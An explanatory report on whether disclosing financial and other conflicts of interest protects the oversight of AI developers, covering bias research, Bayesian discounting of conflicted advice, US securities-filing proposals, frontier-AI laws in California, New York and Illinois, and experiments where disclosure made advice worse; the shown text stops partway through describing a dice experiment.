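# Whether disclosing conflicts of interest protects the oversight of AI developers

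## What a conflict of interest is and who discloses what to whom

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money, could sway a judgement that should serve a primary one, such as public safety. Disclosure means telling those affected, or the public, about the conflict without removing it. Doctors disclose payments from drug companies, scientists disclose who funded their studies, and government officials disclose their shareholdings. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies in business, government, media and academia include, or are limited to, disclosure.

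Disclosure is now also proposed as a remedy for conflicts of interest in the oversight of artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable AI models, and somebody has to judge whether those models are safe to release, whether the companies keep their safety promises, and what rules should bind them. Many of the people who could make these judgments own shares in the companies, receive salaries or fees from them, or hope to work for them.

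The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on doctors and medical researchers, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. Because a conflict is a risk, a researcher who buys shares in a drug company has one from that day on, whatever they later conclude about the drug. If the shares do bias the conclusion, the chapter treats that as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct, which needs different procedures. Whether someone has a conflict therefore depends on their situation, and even a scrupulous person can have a severe one.

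People with conflicts of interest often object that others should look at their record, or at the decision itself, and leave their finances out of it. According to the chapter, outsiders can rarely reconstruct a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. As for the decision, most of the people it affects cannot assess it, and the few who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This second point applies fairly well to AI, since people may discover that a model was wrongly judged safe only once it is in use.

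Secondary interests also include promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and compare, and the National Academies state explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests. Policies with this focus can miss non-financial conflicts. For example, an AI safety tester who hopes for a job at the company under test may have nothing to enter on a financial form.

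Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The National Academies judge severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people a bad decision would affect, and how accountable the decision-maker is. Discretion deserves attention in AI because much depends on the assessor's judgement where methods are unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) notes that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models.

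### Why sincere people are biased

Psychological evidence suggests that honest people also give way to their interests, so good recruitment would probably not solve most of the problem. Dana's *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest* describes bargaining experiments in which pairs of subjects read the same papers from a real lawsuit. The experimenters randomly made one of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and had them negotiate over how to split a pot of money that shrank the longer they argued. If they failed to agree, a neutral judge's ruling decided the split. Before negotiating, each subject privately predicted that ruling, and the experimenters paid for accuracy.

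Plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. The wider the gap within a pair, the less likely the two were to settle and the less each earned. The subjects could not be objective even though they had every reason to be. In a later version, the experimenters assigned roles only after everyone had read the papers, and settlement rates rose markedly. This suggests that the bias arises while people weigh the evidence, not when they announce a view. Dana cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of the mechanism, in which people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one.

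Warning subjects about the bias did little good, because they mostly noticed it in their opponents. Doctors also see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In one survey of medical residents that Dana cites, 61 per cent said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own practice, but only 16 per cent believed this of other doctors. Another study followed 20 physicians who attended seminars sponsored by drug companies. All but one had said beforehand that the seminars would not affect them. Use of the sponsors' drugs at their hospital then rose relative to both its earlier trend and the national average. The sample was small and came from one institution, but the result is consistent with the laboratory work.

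Auditors offer a closer parallel to the people who test AI models. Sah (2023), in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians’ Relationships With Industry?*, recalls that in 2000 executives of leading accounting firms, including Arthur Andersen, assured the US securities regulator that professionalism kept their judgement objective. A year later, Andersen was caught up in the Enron scandal. Andersen's collapse proves little about the other firms, but it shows that such assurances are weak evidence of objectivity.

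None of the subjects in these experiments was judging AI. But the bias seems to require only that a person has a stake in the answer and that the evidence can be read in more than one way, and safety tests of new models produce plenty of such evidence. The experiments cannot show how large the bias would be in those tests.

### From report to action

Disclosure does not change the bias itself, so any protection it gives must come from what other people do with the information. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) studied laws that make organisations publish facts about their products and practices, and described an "action cycle". An organisation produces the information, users notice it, consider it and act on it, and the organisation then notices their response and changes its behaviour. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades completed the cycle. Diners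 saw a letter in the window when choosing where to eat, restaurants with a C lost revenue, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Public reporting of medical errors did not complete it, partly because errors are hard to establish and partly because most patients ignored hospital report cards and had little choice of hospital.

A conflict of interest is a fact about the person judging, so the cycle needs some adapting. For disclosure to protect a decision:

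1. The discloser, meaning the person or body with the conflict, reports the interest in full.
2. The report reaches a recipient who has some part in the decision or depends on it.
3. The recipient understands what the interest is and which way it pushes.
4. The recipient adjusts for it by the right amount.
5. The recipient has the power to act on the adjusted view.

Each of these can fail, and the early ones fail surprisingly often. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a US watchdog group, reports that federal officials never filed 418 required public financial disclosure reports in 2025, up from 110 the year before. *Conflicts of interest in healthcare* (McCartney, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that declarations in British healthcare are usually incomplete or hard to search, and that readers who find them struggle to interpret them. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined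 eighteen disclosure policies on a wider range of subjects and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

Adjusting advice by the right amount for a disclosed conflict is difficult. Suppose an adviser's unbiased estimate of the chance that a model will cause serious harm would be 10 per cent, but owning shares in the developer has lowered it to 6. The regulator should add four points, but learns from the disclosure only that the adviser owns shares, and perhaps their value. If the regulator adds one point, the result is 7 per cent, still far too low. If the regulator adds ten, the result is 16 per cent, which is further from 10 than the adviser's own figure. A conflict is also only a risk of bias, so an adviser who owns shares may still give the right estimate, and any correction would then make it less accurate. According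 to Loewenstein and colleagues, a recipient who has no mental model of how a conflict changes advice will not know what to do with a disclosure and may ignore it.

For disclosure to protect oversight, the recipient must also be able to act on it, which is the requirement people most easily forget. A newspaper reader may correctly conclude that a safety report deserves little trust but have no way to order another.

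### Whose conflicts matter, and who hears about them

Four groups have both a hand in the oversight of AI developers and, often, something to gain from its outcome.

| Group | Likely interest | Main recipient of a disclosure | Decision at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and staff | Shares, pay, stakes in firms that trade with their employer | The company's board, investors, regulators | Whether to release, delay or restrict a model; which firms to buy from |
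| Investors | The value of their holding; stakes in suppliers, customers or rivals | The board, other investors, securities regulators | How much money a company gets, and how hard its owners press for speed |
| Third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or review safety claims) | Fees, future contracts, continued access to models | Readers of the evaluation, the company's board, regulators | Whether a model or a safety claim passes |
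| Officials and expert advisers | Shares, consulting fees, past or future jobs in the industry | Government ethics officers, legislators, the public | What the rules are, how strictly to enforce them, what government buys |

The groups overlap, since people move between companies, evaluators and government, and one person can belong to two at once. The table also captures some interests less well than others, especially those of evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small organisations, vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they assess. They also need access to the models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies grant that access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator that accepts no fee may therefore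 still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

US federal officials disclose their interests either in public reports, which anyone may inspect, or in confidential reports, which go only to their agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* (2023), 29,141 people, mostly senior, filed public reports in 2021, and 342,892 filed confidential ones. Outside experts who serve the government part-time generally file confidentially. An ethics officer at the agency reviews both kinds of report, normally within 60 days, and can negotiate a remedy with the filer.

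Publication lets journalists, rivals and campaigners check what an official has declared, but none of them has to, and few could do much about the decision if they did. A confidential report goes to someone with a duty to read it and some authority to respond, but the public has to trust that this person did respond. That is a lot to ask when a chief executive discloses a conflict to the company's own board. Disclosure in person, as when a doctor tells a patient about a payment or an adviser tells a committee about a shareholding, is the surest way to reach the listener before the decision. It also makes the situation socially awkward for the listener, and Loewenstein and colleagues found that people respond differently when the same information comes from someone other than the adviser.

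### Interests and facts about models

In debates about AI, "transparency" usually means publishing facts about the models themselves, such as test results, known faults or safety procedures, rather than disclosing conflicts of interest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version of the model and the uncertainty in the result. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a margin of error from 74 to 89 per cent. Under a separate heading, it advises evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer. Medical journals make the same distinction. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, has entries for funding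 and authors' conflicts that are separate from those for methods and results.

Disclosure can cover how a test was run or who paid for it. Another laboratory that has the questions, settings and scores can repeat the test regardless of who paid for the original. Who paid becomes important when nobody else can repeat it. Rules that cover one kind of information may not cover the other. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, for example, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want companies to report to investors how AI materially affects their operations and customers. A company could do so thoroughly without mentioning that one of its directors owns part of a supplier.

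*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the leading AI companies, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. That argument concerns information about models and company practices, so it does not show that declaring financial interests is useless. The same paper recommends that auditors be required to declare theirs. If anything, secrecy makes an auditor's interests matter more, since outsiders who cannot see the evidence must rely on the auditor who has seen it.

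### What can follow a disclosure

US federal law addresses conflicts of interest through disclosure, disqualification and divestiture, which the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* calls a "3-D system". Disqualification, or recusal, means stepping out of a decision in which one has a conflict. Federal officials who fail to do so when the law requires it can face criminal penalties. Divestiture, or divestment, means selling or giving up the interest that causes the conflict. According to the US Office of Government Ethics's *Remedies for Financial Conflicts of Interests*, an authorised official may instead grant a waiver when the interest is not substantial.

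Evaluators need a further remedy, because an organisation that depends on fees from AI companies cannot recuse itself from all of them and stay in business. That remedy is independent funding, which means paying for a judgement with money that the company being judged does not control. How independent the funding must be is open to dispute. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, modelled his proposal for an AI watchdog on Finra, the American brokerage regulator, which the brokerage industry funds. Such funding would make the watchdog less dependent on any single company but still dependent on the industry.

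People hold three views on how much disclosure can achieve without these remedies. The most hopeful is that disclosure protects, because recipients who know about a conflict can give the advice less weight, and people who expect to reveal a conflict have a reason to avoid it. A more worried view is that disclosure can do harm, by making conflicted advisers feel freer to slant their advice and listeners more reluctant to turn it down. Others, including Sah, argue that because bias operates unnoticed, disclosure only identifies the problem, and institutions must then remove the conflict or, if they can't, credibly limit its influence.

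## The case for disclosure as protection

Supporters of disclosure argue that conflicted advice is usually still worth having. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may know more about its models than anyone outside it. If the engineer discloses the shares, a regulator can use that knowledge while trusting the advice somewhat less. Supporters add that journalists, courts and rivals can check the declarations. They prefer disclosure to a ban on everyone with an interest, because a ban could exclude most of the experts.

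### Discounting by the right amount

A hypothetical example shows how discounting should work. A regulator thinks a new model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and asks an adviser for a verdict. The adviser is unbiased but makes mistakes, saying "safe" for 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such models, 50 of them safe, the adviser would clear 45 safe models and 10 unsafe ones. Since 45 of the 55 cleared models are safe, a verdict of "safe" should raise the regulator's estimate from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

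Now suppose the adviser owns shares in the developer and says "safe" 98 per cent of the time when the model is safe and 70 per cent of the time when it is not. This adviser clears 49 safe models and 35 unsafe ones. Of those 84 models, 49 are safe, so hearing "safe" from this adviser should raise the estimate to only about 58 per cent.

Under Bayes' theorem, the regulator multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two rates, which is 4.5 for the unbiased adviser (90 divided by 20) and 1.4 for the conflicted one (98 divided by 70). Even starting odds therefore become 4.5 to 1 or 1.4 to 1. A verdict is less informative the more likely the adviser was to give it anyway.

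Warnings, by contrast, are more reliable when they come from the conflicted adviser. That adviser calls 15 of the unsafe models and one of the safe ones "unsafe", so 94 per cent of these warnings are correct, compared with 89 per cent (40 out of 45) for the unbiased adviser. A regulator who knows which way the interest biases the adviser should therefore take a shareholder's warning slightly more seriously than a disinterested adviser's, and ignoring conflicted advisers altogether would mean missing such warnings.

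The right estimate depends on the size of the bias, which a declaration of shares does not reveal. If the shares had shifted the adviser's rates only to 92 and 30 per cent, the right estimate would be 75 per cent. If they had made the adviser say "safe" whatever the evidence, it would be 50. A regulator who thinks that half of all shareholding advisers are unbiased and half are as biased as the one above should estimate about 68 per cent. That is right on average, but too low for the unbiased advisers and too high for the biased ones. The regulator could do better by checking an adviser's past verdicts against what happened later. But that takes many verdicts and a reliable way to learn which models really were safe, and the oversight of advanced AI has so far had little of either.

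The harm from getting the discount wrong depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that holding back a safe model does one unit of harm and releasing an unsafe one does four. The regulator should then release a model only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be safe. A regulator who doesn't know about the adviser's shares takes "safe" to mean 82 per cent likely to be safe. That regulator releases all 84 models that the adviser clears, including 35 unsafe ones, and holds back one safe model. A regulator who discounts correctly releases none of them on this advice alone, and 50 safe models wait for better evidence. Failing to discount therefore does 141 units of harm, while discounting does 50.

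The opposite mistake is to discount an adviser who owns shares but is unbiased. The regulator again holds everything back, which does 50 units of harm, when trusting the adviser would have done 45. Needless discounting therefore adds 5 units of harm here, while failing to discount a biased adviser adds 91. If an unsafe release is only twice as harmful as a needless delay, the threshold for release drops to 67 per cent, and needless discounting becomes the worse mistake, adding 25 units of harm compared with 21. If the two harms are equal, the regulator should release anything more likely safe than not, and hearing about the shares makes no difference, because 58 and 82 per cent both lead to release.

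Discounting is therefore most useful when a wrong release would be much worse than a delay, as many people believe is the case for the most advanced AI models.

### Deterrence, checking and cost

The deterrence argument depends less on what the listener does with the disclosure. An adviser who expects the public to read about a consulting fee may decline it, and a company that would have to report buying from a director's firm may buy elsewhere. Listeners don't have to calculate anything, as long as the person with the conflict expects somebody to mind. Experiments are needed to show whether people do behave this way. The argument also covers only conflicts that people can avoid, which excludes a founder's shares in the company, since the founder will own them whatever the disclosure rules are.

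The best-known statement of the argument about checking is the American judge Louis Brandeis's line that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) quote it in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* to argue for more disclosure by AI companies. In their account, disclosure turns what a company privately knows into facts that others can verify, and auditors, banks, journalists and securities lawyers then use those facts to keep most firms honest. A member of the public who doesn't know how to discount a safety report can still benefit if a reporter or a rival finds the problem.

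Strauss and O'Reilly write about companies' risks and finances, and they assert that good disclosure works but do not measure its effect. But their argument may apply even better to personal conflicts of interest. Bias is hard to prove, while a false declaration is fairly easy to prove, because the person either owned the shares on that date or did not. A court can therefore decide whether someone has broken a duty to declare.

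Courts already use companies' statements in this way. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of US class actions in which investors alleged that companies made misleading statements about AI. There were 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024, and 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote. The suits are few and concern statements made to investors, but they show that a published statement gives people something to sue over.

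The last argument is that if experts are scarce, a strict ban on conflicts could leave oversight to people who are independent but not competent, while disclosure would let the competent ones serve. Few people understand the most advanced models well enough to judge them, and many of those who do learned at AI companies, where pay often includes shares. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that independent examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, or the companies could "run circles around them". In the opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Bramwell describes the auditors that a new Illinois law calls for as a profession that does not exist.

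The strength of this argument depends on what the ban covers. A ban on anyone who has worked in the industry would permanently exclude many experts. A ban on owning shares would exclude fewer, because experts can sell their shares, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The shortage of experts should also ease as more people train for the work, so the argument supports disclosure better as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent substitute for independence.

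### The plan to use US securities filings

In a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, Strauss and colleagues propose relying on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for AI disclosure. The SEC is the US regulator that makes public companies report to investors. These companies publish a long report each year, the 10-K, and file a short notice, the 8-K, usually within four business days of an important event. Many of these duties depend on whether a fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how serious it would be.

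The plan follows a 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report serious cyber incidents on the 8-K and describe how they manage cyber risk in the 10-K. Strauss and colleagues would first have the SEC explain which facts about AI count as material. They would then add an item to the 8-K for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. A new section of the 10-K would cover how the company uses and tests AI, who on the board and in management is responsible for it, and which suppliers it relies on. The SEC would prosecute misleading claims. The Social Science Research Council's *New Policy Note Proposes Framework for AI Governance* describes the aim as disciplining the use of AI and improving market oversight.

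To show why companies need a mandate, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 notices about AI that public companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial agreements or financial results, and few mentioned safety. Of the notices whose tone a language model could classify, it rated about two-thirds positive. Companies evidently volunteer good news more readily than bad. This supports making disclosure compulsory, though it does not show that investors would use the extra information to press for safety. Strauss and colleagues believe that the cybersecurity rule, together with strong enforcement, has made reports faster and easier to compare.

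OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the brief appeared, so most of these duties would not have applied to them. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, for making it easier to stay private. Before the Act, a company had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders on its books. The Act raised this threshold to 2,000, or 500 who fall below the income and wealth tests for "accredited" investors. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count. A special purpose vehicle, a company that investors set up to pool their money, counts as a single shareholder even if 300 people invest through it.

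Under the plan, regulators would count all 300, and more employees. The plan would also require companies to report once they pass a limit on private fundraising, perhaps $1 billion over their lifetime or 250 shareholders. The leading AI companies have raised far more than $1 billion.

Almost everything the plan would add to the forms concerns risks, incidents and governance. The plan would add no new duty for an AI company's leaders to declare their investments. The proposal to extend the forms to private companies could do more about conflicts than the new AI items, because public companies already have to report their leaders' shareholdings and significant related-party transactions (deals with their own leaders, large owners or firms in which these people have an interest).

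In discussing a proposal by the Long Term Stock Exchange to end quarterly reporting, the brief also discloses that one of its own authors, Tim O'Reilly, is an investor in the exchange. Readers learn that the interest exists and can guess which way it might bias the brief, but they aren't told how large it is. Most disclosures in articles and reports take this form.

### What three state laws require

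California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the developers of "frontier models", which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In all three states, these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The laws differ much more on financial interests.

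| Law or proposal | Safety practices | Ownership of the developer | Auditors' financial interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science Research Council plan | Public reports on AI risks and incidents that matter to investors | No new duty; existing rules would apply to private firms that had to start reporting | None |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | None | None |
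| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | Large owners listed in a filing to the state, from 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports, yearly audit | Large owners listed in a filing to the state, from 2027 | Ban on financial interests between auditor and developer; audit staff's conflicts disclosed, from 2028 |

California's law deals only with safety practices. According to its text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lawmakers found that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They therefore made reporting compulsory and protected employees who report dangers. A developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model,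 but it need not reveal what it paid them or whether it owns part of their business. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that this clause, which New York's law shares, requires the company only to describe its own policy, not to have an audit.

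The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes safety duties similar to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent company is publicly traded, the developer need list only those who own at least half of it.

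These thresholds leave out some very large interests. A person with a 4 per cent stake in a private company worth $100 billion has $4 billion invested in it and need not be named. Even a founder who owns 40 per cent of a publicly traded company would be missing from the state's list, though federal rules already require holders of more than 5 per cent of such a company's shares to identify themselves. The statement also covers only stakes in the developer, so it would not reveal that a named owner also owns a chip supplier, or that a safety official at the company has invested in a rival. Of the people who oversee AI developers, it covers large investors and company leaders with big enough holdings, but not evaluators, government officials or expert advisers.

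It is uncertain whether journalists and rivals will see the lists. Developers file them with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but the section does not expressly require it to publish the owners' names. The Act's exemptions from public-records requests for incident reports and certain risk assessments do not cover ownership statements, so a reporter might obtain one by requesting it.

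A developer that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The ban on unregistered developers operating could be a much stronger threat, if the state enforces it. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November 2026.

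Illinois copied New York's ownership rules almost word for word, except that developers must renew their statements every year instead of every two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's comparison, calls the yearly independent audit the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check that they comply with the law's safety requirements. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

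The audit report must name the people who worked on it, describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and state any conflicts those people have. The developer must publish a copy on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but these exceptions would not normally cover an auditor's shareholding. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires anyone who checks an AI developer to disclose financial interests to the public.

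As written, the Illinois law bans financial interests between the developer and the auditing organisation, but only requires the individuals who do the work to disclose their conflicts. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers an auditing firm whose partners personally own shares in the developer. It clearly allows the auditor to earn fees from the developer, and the auditor may hope to be hired again the next year. Readers of the published report will know that the developer paid for the audit, because the law requires the developer to hire the auditor, but they may not learn how much of the auditor's income came from the developer.

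New York may soon go beyond its own disclosure rules. In late October 2026, two state legislators introduced a second RAISE Act, which would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Snyder, who supports the bill, told StateScoop that much of what regulators now know comes from what companies choose to disclose, or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it.

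## The case that disclosure can harm the people it should protect

Arguments for disclosure assume that it doesn't change the advice, so a listener who learns of a conflict can only decide better. Experiments since 2005 have cast doubt on this. In some, advisers slanted their advice further when the listener knew about the conflict. In others, listeners trusted the advice less but followed it more often. Either way, the listener might have decided better without the disclosure.

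### The coin-jar experiment

The first of these experiments appeared in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the results in full. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly made each one an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from roughly three feet away, and guessed its value. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For every jar, the adviser wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter shuffled the forms and handed one to each estimator, and the students stayed anonymous.

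Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of a jar's true value, less for larger errors, and nothing for errors of more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had a reason to give accurate advice. The others earned more the further their estimator overshot, up to $5.50. For some of these conflicted advisers, the form disclosed the incentive to the estimator in large bold type under the suggestion. For the rest, it did not mention the incentive. Advisers also wrote down their private estimate of each jar's value and earned a bonus if they were close.

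The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, high or low | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
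| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Conflicted advisers made suggestions about $7 above their private estimates with disclosure, compared with about $3 without it. Estimators who received the warning discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions had gone up by $4, so the guesses still rose. These estimators earned about a fifth less than those who received no warning, and their advisers earned about a quarter more.

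The more inflated suggestions and larger errors are unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in earnings narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance, and the rise in the average guess clearly misses it. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice moved their guesses closer to the true values on average, and with disclosure the average guess was within two cents of the jars' average value. Estimators still earned less because their individual guesses were further off, both too high and too low. Such errors cancel out in an average across many students, but not for a regulator who makes one decision about one model.

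Disclosure can fail partly because people struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Some first saw the figure 422 million and others 141 million. Some of the students also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. The warnings did not significantly change how much the figures influenced the students' estimates.

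*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used a more familiar task, estimating the sale prices of four houses near the campus. Cain's dissertation gives the details of this study too. Advisers knew what comparable houses had sold for, and each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for all four houses. Conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write the warning by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

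This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, which generally moved them towards the right answer, but they still did worse. Estimators earned $1.86 a house when their adviser had no conflict, $1.37 when the adviser had an undisclosed conflict, and $0.87 when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure therefore reduced their earnings by about as much again as the conflict itself.

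In 2019 Sah repeated the house-price study of Cain and colleagues, with slight changes for the estimators. Advisers again inflated their suggestions more when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure led estimators to guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more, but in the two studies combined, estimators earned less with disclosure than without. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the loss to estimators. Sah has often worked with Cain and Loewenstein, so a replication by researchers with no link to them would be stronger evidence.

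### Why advisers slant their advice further

One explanation is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) compares disclosure to a signal that makes listeners cover their ears and advisers "yell even louder".

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model will cause serious harm, and the developer wants to bring that estimate down to 10 per cent. If the regulator gives 80 per cent of the weight to the developer's figure and the rest to its own, the developer can reach 10 per cent by claiming a risk of 7.5 per cent. If a disclosure cuts the weight on the developer's figure to 50 per cent, the developer has to claim that there is no risk to get the same result.

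A developer that expects a regulator to discount its figures might exaggerate them to compensate. But nobody would believe an extreme figure, so the developer might do better to name a moderate one. In theory, then, discounting could make advice more or less biased. One of the 2011 studies looked for strategic exaggeration. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, while a smaller group toned it down.

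The other explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice because they have been open about the bias. Most professionals feel some duty to the people they advise and would feel guilty about misleading them, but biased advice can seem fair once the listener knows about the conflict. To test this separately, the 2011 paper included a study in which participants judged the ethics of deliberately misleading advice and had no listener's discounting to counteract. They considered the advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Loewenstein and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of moral licensing. It shows that disclosure changes what people think is acceptable, though people do not always act on such judgments.

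Psychologists also use "moral licensing" for a broader idea, that any good deed makes people more willing to behave badly afterwards. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a "moral balance sheet". Many online studies have failed to reproduce this broader effect. A meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), links its size to whether other people are watching, and the evidence that people do it to satisfy their own conscience is inconclusive. These doubts bear only partly on disclosure, because disclosing a conflict could lead an adviser to behave worse if they feel the listener can now look after themselves, even if they don't feel virtuous.

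How an adviser reacts to disclosure also seems to depend on the setting. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias as well as increase it. Disclosure makes advisers think about what their profession expects, so it improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm was to look after oneself. AI auditing has had much less time than medicine to develop such norms, so nobody can be sure which norm a disclosure would bring to mind.

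Concern for reputation may not prevent self-serving advice once conflicts of interest are disclosed. In a later jar experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, clients rated their advisers, and the ratings reduced self-serving advice only when advisers did not have to disclose their conflicts. When advisers had to disclose, clients expected self-serving advice and advisers gave it. An AI evaluator that values its reputation might likewise be less careful once everyone knows that the developer pays it.

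Disclosure has had more encouraging results in some experiments where listeners can punish advisers. Cain and Banker object that listeners in those experiments could tell when an adviser had lied. They argue that the danger lies in cases of plausible deniability, where the adviser's view is biased but could be sincere, and often is.

Claims about AI models can be statements of fact or opinions. If a developer reports a score of 90 on a test and the model really scored 70, anyone who can repeat the test can show that the report was false. If the developer reports 70 and says that 70 is safe enough, it is giving an opinion that nobody can easily prove dishonest. Disclosure is more likely to cause harm when the claim is an opinion, and decisions to release a model usually rest on such opinions.

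### Why listeners follow advice they distrust

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied how listeners respond when the adviser is present. In their first experiment, they invited 240 members of the public to a research truck in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who had to pick one of two dice and roll it for a prize. The best prize on die A was a $20 Amazon voucher, while die B offered nothing worth more than $5. The choosers saw both lists of prizes, so they needed no expertise to tell which die was better. In a trial run with no advisers, 98 per cent preferred die A.

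Conflicted advisers got their own roll only if the chooser picked die B. Those in the disclosure group had to write this on the advice form, including the words "it is in my interest that you choose die B". The adviser then handed over the form and watched the chooser decide.

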